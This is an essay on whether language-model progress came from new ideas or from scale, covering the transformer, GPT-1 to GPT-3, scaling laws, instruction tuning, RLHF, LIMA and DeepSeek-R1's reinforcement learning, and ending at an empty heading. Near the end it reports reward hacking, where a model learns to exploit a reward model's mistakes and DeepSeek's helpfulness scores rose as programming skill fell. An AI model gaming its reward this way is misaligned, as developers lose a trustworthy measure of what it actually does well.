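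In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, a supplement to their book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the transformer a large breakthrough by a handful of people, "without which current AIs would not exist". They add that the next such breakthrough might push AI past a critical threshold. They are right that the systems people actually built depended on the transformer. If they mean that nothing else could have led to comparable systems, the results from recurrent networks count against their claim.

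Without the transformer, I think progress would more likely have been delayed by a few years than unaffected or permanently blocked, but nobody can check this. Merrill and colleagues trace the linear trick in recurrent networks to work by Bradbury and colleagues from about the same time as the transformer, so an alternative was already in reach. Mamba, which made such networks a serious option for language, came out in 2023, six years after the transformer. The delay would probably have been shorter than that, because most of the people who might have improved recurrent networks were working on transformers. On the other hand, the modern alternatives borrow from the transformer. Merrill and colleagues' recurrent layers use queries, keys and values and slot into a transformer in place of attention.

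The other reading is that the transformer was valuable because it let developers use more compute. Two things support this: Vaswani and colleagues gave it as their motive, and recurrent networks recovered once they too could train in parallel. But compute doesn't explain all of the transformer's advantage. The old LSTMs did worse than transformers on long text even with equal data and parameters. Vaswani and colleagues also trained a transformer to work out the grammatical structure of sentences from only 40,000 examples, too few to make use of much compute. It scored 91.3, against 88.3 for an earlier general-purpose recurrent model, although a specialised recurrent parser still did better.

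The two readings also conflict less than they seem to. Sutton argues in his essay that cheap computation improves results once somebody finds a way to use it. The transformer was one such way and plain LSTMs were not, which counts against the claim that the methods available before 2017 only needed more compute and data. Every design that now rivals the transformer also needed its own idea, whether a linear update, a new use of Newton's method or a mixture of layers. Amodei's list of seven things that matter omits the network's design, which looks reasonable only among designs that train in parallel and make good use of distant text. Developers needed to find one such design, and several appear to have existed.

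## Were GPT-2 and GPT-3 inventions or bets on scale?

OpenAI built its first three GPT models on the transformer and changed the design very little from one to the next. Between June 2018 and May 2020, the parameter count rose about 1,500-fold and the training compute roughly 3,000-fold, so the series is the best evidence for the view that progress came from scaling known methods. The opposing argument starts from OpenAI's choice of what to scale, since in 2018 it was far from obvious that a program trained only to predict the next word would pick up general skills.

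### What changed from one model to the next

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They took the decoder, the half of the 2017 translation system that writes the output, and trained it to predict the next token in a collection of unpublished books. Others had already used a decoder on its own. GPT-1 also differed from the 2017 system in learning its position markers and using a smoother function, GELU, inside each layer. The team then fine-tuned the model for each task by training it further on labelled examples. It beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks.

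For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, moved layer normalisation to the start of each block and added another after the last block. They shrank some of the starting weights to allow for the greater depth, and enlarged the vocabulary to 50,257 tokens, built from bytes so that the model could handle any text. They also doubled the length of the passages and used more of them in each update. These changes keep a deep network stable or let it process more text, and none of them alters how attention works.

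GPT-3's design differed from GPT-2's in one way. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) alternated ordinary attention layers with layers that compare each token only with nearby ones, which reduces computation. They borrowed this technique from an earlier OpenAI model and described the rest of their approach as "relatively straightforward scaling up".

| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
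|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| Longest passage, in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training text | over 7,000 books | about 8 million web pages | filtered web crawl, other web pages, books, Wikipedia |
| Training compute, in FLOP | about 10²⁰ | about 4 × 10²¹ | about 3 × 10²³ |
| Estimated cost | about $2,000 | about $60,000 | about $5 million |

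GPT-3's compute is calculated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, over 300 billion training tokens. OpenAI published no total for GPT-2, so its figure is an outside estimate. The GPT-1 figure is rougher and assumes 100 passes over about a billion words of books. The $5 million cost for GPT-3 comes from Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The other two costs apply the same price per FLOP, and they are probably too low because older chips did less arithmetic per dollar.

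GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2. By outside estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, used around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a similar multiple of GPT-3's compute.

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of it, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same mixture of text and for the same 300 billion tokens. Differences between these eight models come almost entirely from size and the compute that goes with it. Comparing GPT-1 with GPT-3 can't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-3 was also trained on better text.

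### How a guess became a forecast

In 2019, test scores gave reason to doubt that a much larger model would be worth the money. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which people can do only if they have read at least 50 tokens of it. From smallest to largest, the four sizes of GPT-2 scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%. Each step up roughly doubled or tripled the model's size but raised the score by less than the step before.

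The loss gave a steadier signal. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a scaling law for compute, with no term for the irreducible loss:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

They measured C in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and fitted C₀ as 3.1 × 10⁸. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.76. Branwen estimates from the curve in the GPT-3 paper that the model reached a loss of about 1.73. The two figures come from different collections of text, so there was little reason to expect them to match this closely. Still, Brown and colleagues found that the power law held over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations.

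(Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss. He measured GPT-2's loss in bits and GPT-3's in natural logarithms. In natural logarithms the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.7, or by a quarter.)

The scaling laws also guided how OpenAI divided compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a tenfold increase in compute go into a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice as much text. For a run of GPT-3's size, their formula gives roughly 300 billion tokens, which is what OpenAI used. Brown and colleagues say they relied on this analysis in training larger models on less text than was usual, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also traces GPT-3's size to this advice. DeepMind's 2022 correction implies that a smaller model trained on more text would have done better. The influence is unsurprising, since all ten people who wrote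 the scaling study also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

The forecast still left plenty of risk. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted it to models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. They also noticed that their equations contradicted each other at larger scales, where the loss predicted from compute falls below the lowest loss that the amount of training text allows. They expected the laws to fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, and thought the true point could be ten times lower or higher. GPT-3 fell inside that margin of error. OpenAI had a much better basis for the decision than it would have had a year earlier, but it could easily have paid for a model whose loss was higher than predicted.

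### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 became famous for in-context learning. A user writes a prompt with worked examples, typically 10 to 100, and then a new question, and the model continues the pattern. It does this without training on the task or any change to its parameters.

The approach had shown some promise with GPT-2, but the scores were poor. GPT-2 answered only 4% of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-3 answered 14.6% with no examples in the prompt and 29.9% with as many as would fit. Brown and colleagues compared the sizes on several other tests, with examples in the prompt for each:

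| Test | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half right | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80% |
| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 55% at most | 65% |
| Readers' accuracy in telling machine-written news from human-written (chance is 50%) | 55% | 52% |

College applicants had averaged 57% on the analogies. On the news test, readers were right 76% of the time with the smallest model.

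GPT-3 might have memorized the arithmetic answers, so Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. The model's wrong answers often looked like a failure to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was calculating answers rather than recalling them. A bug had left some material from other tests in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much. Their analysis found that the overlap made little difference to most scores.

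Part of GPT-3's improvement on LAMBADA came from the prompt format. A model has no way to know that the test requires exactly one word, so OpenAI rewrote it as fill-in-the-blank and gave examples. This raised GPT-3's score from 76% to 86%. With the new format, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version beat the published score of Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model more than six times its size, so on this test a better prompt more than made up for the difference in parameters. But the same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so its benefit depended on scale.

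Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve with scale, and they trained GPT-3 partly to find out. But they could not calculate from the scaling law that reliable addition would appear somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen writes that he knows of nobody who had predicted the new abilities quantitatively. He also could not say what a larger model would learn next.

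### Why OpenAI went first

Google had invented the transformer and had far more money and chips than OpenAI. Its sister company DeepMind had shown that it would pay for large training runs. Branwen cites OpenAI's estimate that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, half of what GPT-3 needed. Lack of compute therefore can't explain why neither company built GPT-3.

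Branwen's explanation is that they didn't believe it would work. He says OpenAI held a strong scaling hypothesis, that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions of it. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data. He thinks DeepMind held a weaker version, in which each ability of the brain needs its own algorithm and only the finished pieces can be scaled up. Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, preferred research it could soon use in products such as Google Translate.

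People at OpenAI described their attitude in similar terms. In a remark that Branwen reproduces, Ilya Sutskever recalled that the ideas for large neural networks "were all there", that labelled data and compute were in short supply, and that the last missing ingredient was conviction. He seems to have been talking about the earlier rise of deep learning, which depended on labelled data, but being right about that could easily have made him willing to bet again. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, said that the team building OpenAI's programs for the video game Dota 2 "kept waiting to hit a wall" and never seemed to. Dario Amodei has traced his conviction to the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017.

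Capital helps explain how OpenAI could act on its belief in scale, but it hardly explains why Google held back. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. A training run costing about $5 million was small beside that investment and trivial for Google.

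Branwen was judging these companies from outside, and his contrast is too sharp. Google had published T5, with 11 billion parameters, in 2019, when GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Nvidia had trained a model with 8 billion, and Microsoft reached 17 billion with Turing-NLG early in 2020. Several companies were already scaling up, by a factor of about two at a time. OpenAI made GPT-3 ten times larger than the largest of these models and gave up fine-tuning for each task, which most of the field still relied on.

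Other organisations were slow to respond at first, and five months after GPT-3, Branwen could find no new model larger than Turing-NLG. By his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own equivalents, Facebook was about to release one publicly, and both Google laboratories had made scaling a priority. That is quick for copying such an expensive project, but it isn't good evidence that the original decision was easy, because a manager at Google who proposed a model of that size after May 2020 could point to one that worked. Branwen had quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's similar view that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built at all.

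### The idea behind the bet

In 2018 it was an open question whether next-word prediction was the thing to scale. Those who argue that GPT-2 and GPT-3 required no insight take the answer for granted. Radford and colleagues wrote in the GPT-1 paper that it was unclear which training objective would teach a network the most useful things about text. Researchers had tried predicting text, translating it and judging whether passages were coherent, and each had worked best on different tasks.

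GPT-2 added a bolder idea, that a model might need no training on specific tasks. Radford and colleagues reasoned that ordinary text contains demonstrations of many tasks. For example, one page in their training data quotes someone who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum", so predicting that sentence well takes a little translation. A perfect predictor of all text would therefore also translate and answer questions perfectly, at least where the text contains the right answers. It was unclear whether training could get close to that. Their early experiments in a simplified setting showed that models can learn this way, but much more slowly than from labelled examples. They called their belief that a large enough model would manage it on real text "speculation".

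*The Scaling Hypothesis* explains why the speculation might hold. Branwen measures a model's loss as the number of bits it needs to encode each character. An untrained model needs 8. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, and learning the vocabulary reduces it to 3 or 4. By about 2, the sentences begin to make sense. People need roughly 0.7. The easy gains come early, and the remaining ones are hard. For example, a model that always chooses the right pronoun in a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream "because she likes sweet things" needs only slightly fewer bits than one that guesses between "he" and "she", a difference of less than 0.02 per character. Training has to find thousands of such improvements, many of which depend on grammar, facts or reasoning.

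Branwen admits that he never found this argument convincing before GPT-3. The signal from reasoning in text is so faint that a network might have needed more text than exists to learn it. The network might also have kept memorising facts forever, or had the wrong design for abstraction. These worries were reasonable, and only an expensive experiment could settle them.

The idea had close precedents, though. The GPT-1 paper credits Dai and Le, and then Howard and Ruder, with pretraining a network to predict text and fine-tuning it afterwards, in both cases using LSTMs. In 2018, McCann and colleagues introduced the approach of writing the task itself in ordinary words. Several groups came close to the idea within a few years, so it was probably not very hard to find. OpenAI's distinctive contribution was to take the idea more seriously than anyone else and pay to test it.

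The test also needed engineering that didn't come with the transformer. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and each chip OpenAI used held at most 32. Brown and colleagues had to spread the model over many chips, splitting up both its layers and individual matrix multiplications, while keeping the traffic between chips low. They also had to clean the training text, filtering 45 terabytes of compressed web pages down to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled good writing, and removing near-duplicates. They then trained the model on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the web crawl.

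GPT-2 has a better claim than GPT-3 to being an invention. It tested a new and doubtful idea about what a model can learn from prediction, and many laboratories could have afforded to do the same. GPT-3 was mostly a bet on scale, supported by a forecast, and it required a lot of difficult engineering.

### What became of the doubts

In 2020 Bisk and colleagues argued that adding more hardware and data "is not the path forward", because a recent doubling in the size of the best language models had gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. Brown and colleagues answered them directly with GPT-3, which was ten times the size of Turing-NLG and beat it by 8 points with no examples in the prompt. That is about 2.4 points per doubling, so larger models were still improving on that test.

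GPT-3 had weaknesses that sceptics could point to. It scored lower on Natural Questions than a fine-tuned version of T5 a sixteenth of its size, though it scored clearly higher on another quiz, TriviaQA. On a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, every version except the largest did no better than chance, and the largest was still well short of the best systems. No version could reverse the letters of a word. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, researchers were disappointed at first because the paper showed modest gains for a great deal of money. Half a year later, it had won a Best Paper award and people were calling the result obvious. Branwen is hardly neutral, but the imitations by rival laboratories support this account.

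His record since then is mixed. In 2022 he predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and ChatGPT proved him wrong within months. He also expected scale alone to stop image-recognition systems from being fooled by tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. In a note added in 2025, he marks that as not yet proven.

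## Did instruction tuning and human feedback add capability or bring out what was already there?

GPT-3 had many skills, but it often failed to do what a user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. It replied with three more requests for stories. That is a reasonable continuation of a web page that lists writing exercises, and GPT-3 had been trained only to predict web pages.

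Developers found that a little post-training makes a pretrained model far more helpful. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches new skills or only brings out skills the model already has. If it only brings them out, most of what the model can do is due to pretraining, and so largely to scale.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model further on written instructions paired with good answers, still by having it predict the next token. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested this at Google on a model with 137 billion parameters. They took 62 existing datasets, such as reviews labelled positive or negative, and wrote ten templates for each to turn its examples into plain-language instructions. They called the tuned model FLAN.

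"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN, a model tuned on instructions, could follow instructions for kinds of task it had not been tuned on. The paper sorted its datasets into 12 kinds of task and, when testing FLAN on one kind, left every dataset of that kind out of the tuning. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. That count uses the best prompt template for each dataset, and the two models had different pretraining. Comparing FLAN with the same model before tuning isolates the effect of tuning more clearly, and FLAN did better on most datasets there too.

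Tuning helped on only three of the seven tests that ask the model to finish a sentence or passage. Pretraining already trains the model to do this, so an instruction adds little. This fits the view that tuning mainly helps a model identify which task it has been given. The instructions themselves also mattered, since models tuned on the same examples without them did much worse on new tasks.

The tuning run processed about 250 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining collection. But in these experiments the idea helped only the large models. Tuning improved performance on unseen tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters and worsened it for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small models used up their capacity learning the tuning tasks.

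### Where human feedback came from

Instruction tuning needs people who can write a good answer, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was meant for goals that people can recognise when they are met but can't easily specify or demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of teaching a robot to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and the robot might satisfy the formula without doing what the programmer wanted.

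Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. One network learned to predict these choices, and another learned to act in ways the first network scored highly. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

They were trying to solve a problem of control, and presented this as a step towards making AI systems pursue the goals people actually have. Their experiments involved no language models. They credited earlier researchers with the basic approach and described their own contribution as scaling it up to modern neural networks, so RLHF is partly an old idea made practical. Two of the six, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later worked on GPT-3.

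### The three steps

Researchers had already used RLHF to train models to summarise text when Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 to handle a much wider range of requests. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

OpenAI first had about 40 contractors write good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, then tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers.

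The next step was a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained the reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The loss works as it does in pretraining, except that the person's choice replaces the next token. Chess ratings work in a similar way, and the formula goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Ranking also uses a contractor's time efficiently, because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs.

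In the last step, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. It maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability of that answer under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the model from the first step. The second term penalizes drifting from that earlier model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If an answer becomes 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 4.6β.

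The reward model only approximates what people want, so without the penalty, training can push the model towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues got poor results with the penalty's weight, β, at 0 and also at 2, and the best value was between 0.01 and 0.02. The main version of InstructGPT also kept training on some pretraining text to limit the damage to its other skills.

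### What improved and what did not

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

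Tuning the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Training on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. The contractors' wages were an additional cost. The versions of GPT-3 all trained on the same amount of text, so a model 135 times larger also used roughly 135 times the compute. Measured by human preference, the compute-equivalent gain from tuning was therefore more than 100, a bigger multiple than the whole step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

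A good prompt can provide some of the same benefit. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would make GPT-3 better at following instructions. When GPT-3 used the best one, contractors preferred InstructGPT only 71% of the time. At least part of InstructGPT's advantage therefore came from ability that GPT-3 already had.

The results on standard tests look completely different. These are the scores with no examples in the prompt:

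| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need reasoning over a passage (DROP) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

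Tuning raised the small model's HellaSwag score by 0.3 points, while increasing the model's size raised it by 23. Tuning lowered scores on the other three tests at both sizes. The small model that contractors preferred to GPT-3 was clearly worse than GPT-3 on all four tests. By these measures, the compute-equivalent gain was about 1 or less.

InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotypes. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, about the same amount without that instruction, and more when instructed to be toxic. It could also accept a false premise, as when it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating and offered several theories.

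One exception is TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, on which InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. This improvement doesn't require new knowledge, because a model that imitates the web will repeat a common myth even if the correct answer is also in its training text.

OpenAI found a similar pattern a year later. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards. Some individual scores changed more, rising from 57.5% to 67.5% on one mathematics exam and falling from 91.4% to 86.2% on another. OpenAI left out written answers because it had no fair way to compare them.

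### The case that tuning only changes style

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the opposing view the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. People then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than the answer of an OpenAI model trained with human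 feedback in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same pretrained model tuned on 52,000 examples. This last comparison is the most useful because the other systems all started from different pretrained models.

In further experiments with a smaller model, using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve results, but using more varied prompts and better answers did. The thousand examples also included no conversations. LIMA could still hold one, though only 45% of its replies were rated excellent, and adding 30 sample dialogues raised this to 76%. Thirty dialogues are unlikely to have taught a model how to converse, so it must have learned most of that from pretraining.

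Still, people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases, and Zhou and colleagues admit that LIMA is less robust than commercial products. Their main test also measured which answers people preferred, and the InstructGPT results had already shown how far preference can diverge from accuracy.

### Style is quick to learn, and mathematics is not

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that preference judgements can be misleading. They tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked answers. The mathematics copy solved 46.5% of new problems and the LIMA copy solved 14.7%. But GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA team's instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. On multi-step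 factual questions, however, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model.

Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the errors by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. This is good evidence that a few examples are not always enough. It is weaker evidence that tuning creates ability, because the extra examples may have taught the model to apply reasoning it already had, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

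*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to separate style from skill by retraining only the network's output layer, which converts its internal results into token probabilities. This was enough to make a model's answers safe and inoffensive, but the model still did much worse than a fully tuned one on school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the two sides have been arguing about different things because nobody had defined "superficial". They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to a given score. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the parameters. On school mathematics, the pretrained models they tested, which had been trained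 on terabytes of data, scored below 30%. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph of text, raised the largest, a 32-billion-parameter model, to 72.2%.

This supports a version of the hypothesis in which a small amount of information takes a pretrained model most of the way to a good score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra by saying that this version allows the last few points to require a lot of information. They also see no reason why the knowledge should be accessible through the output layer alone.

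Their results also limit the hypothesis. With SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best mathematics score they could reach was 58.4% starting from the pretrained version and 82.8% starting from the fully post-trained one. Some of that difference may be because the developers had included the dataset's training problems in post-training, but it is large for a process that supposedly only changes style.

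Program length is also a flawed measure of how much an idea contributed, because a short program can be hard to find. A safe's combination may be only six digits long, but someone who doesn't know it could need a million attempts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the finished program but not the data and compute they used to find it. A short program therefore shows that tuning adds little information, but doesn't show how hard it was to discover what to add.

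Post-training can also change more than the format of an answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that a model mostly retains the information it represents about a text, but that post-training changes how it uses that information to answer questions, sometimes for the worse. The changes involved weights in the network's early layers, far from its output.

### How much credit the idea deserves

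Measuring progress by loss would make tuning look harmful. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on demonstrations held back from training began to rise after one pass through the data, while people's ratings kept improving. Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing with LIMA. A 2026 blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists RLHF among the important changes that can't really be expressed as gains in efficiency. That is correct if efficiency has to be a single number, because the same training improved preference ratings as much as a more than 100-fold increase in compute, but didn't improve, and sometimes lowered, scores on several tests of reading and translation.

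Most of the knowledge in these models can fairly be credited to pretraining, which supports the view that progress needed no new insight. Their usefulness is harder to explain that way. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than the smallest InstructGPT model, yet people preferred the smaller model's answers, so a developer who relied on size alone would have paid a great deal for a worse-liked model. The ideas that made the smaller model more useful were cheap to apply and had clear precedents, but somebody had to find them and work out which data to use. For example, when OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's datasets, contractors rated it slightly below the version tuned only on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts.

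Nearly all this evidence concerns models that learn from people's answers or preferences. It is a weaker guide to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, where a model can train on problems that nobody has written a solution for.

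## Is reinforcement-learned reasoning a new idea or a new way to spend compute?

In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning and showed that its mathematics score rose with more of that training, but did not publish the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores, and explained how it was trained. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also describes an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is a cleaner test of reinforcement-learned reasoning because it went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no human feedback or worked examples in between.

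The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the answer and sets the reward, whereas RLHF bases the reward on people's preferences.

### How the training works

DeepSeek started with a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion run for each token. Each question went into a fixed template with one place for reasoning and another for the final answer. The training then repeated four steps:

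1. The model writes several answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In programming it runs the code against a set of tests. A second reward is for keeping to the template.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. The training algorithm makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely, token by token.

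The score in the third step is:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and four answers end in 408, 398, 418 and 428. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 (leaving out the reward for format). Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer scores 0.75 / 0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.58. The scores change as the model improves:

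| Right answers in the group | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | none | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | none |

A rare correct answer changes the model a lot, and so does a rare wrong one. If the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from it.

The method is crude because every token in an answer gets the same score. A solution with nineteen good steps and one slip counts as wrong, and training makes all twenty steps less likely. Useful steps still appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, and the run was long enough for the model to learn from this difference. It lasted 10,400 rounds, with 32 questions per round and about 5.3 million answers in total. As in RLHF, the model was penalized for drifting from an earlier version of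 itself, but DeepSeek replaced that version with a newer one every 400 rounds, so the model could change a lot over the run.

DeepSeek gave the model no examples of how to reason. During training its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent only after about 8,000 rounds.

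### What it achieved and what it needed

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Its score on the 2024 contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when it answered each question several times and DeepSeek counted the most common answer. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because a raw pretrained model is bad at answering questions. The same base model scored 39.2% after ordinary post-training. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the rest of the gain, because R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad later than the base model's training data, compared with 43.2% for the version with ordinary post-training.

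The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which Guo and colleagues valued at $202,000. This was only 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). If DeepSeek had used the same compute for more pretraining, the loss would have fallen by about 0.2%, according to the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020. Loss doesn't translate precisely into contest scores, but so small a change seems very unlikely to have doubled them.

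Some of the gain came from using more compute to produce each answer, because longer answers take more arithmetic. After 8,200 rounds of training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the typical length and the accuracy jumped.

The training also needed a base model that was already fairly good. If a model solves a problem on 15.6% of attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including a correct one. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the compute goes to groups with no correct answer to learn from. A weak model would therefore have learned very little from hard questions, however good the algorithm.

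Guo and colleagues say that their pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for the training to select from. The text also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of R1-Zero's reasoning ability may have come from them. When the team ran similar reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, it reached only 47.0% on the AIME. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that a model of the same size scored 72.6% when the team instead trained it on answers from the full R1. The smaller model learned much more from examples of good reasoning than from trial and error.

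Earlier attempts also lacked a reliable reward. In a long training run, a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of an RLHF reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. A program that compares the model's answer with the correct number is much harder to exploit. DeepSeek saw reward hacking with its reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests.

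DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods early in the development of R1, and both failed. One rewarded each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the step rewards encouraged reward hacking. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and had worked well for Go. It needed a second network to score unfinished answers, and that network proved too hard to train. For R1-Zero, a reward for the final answer and its format was enough.

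### Does it add ability?

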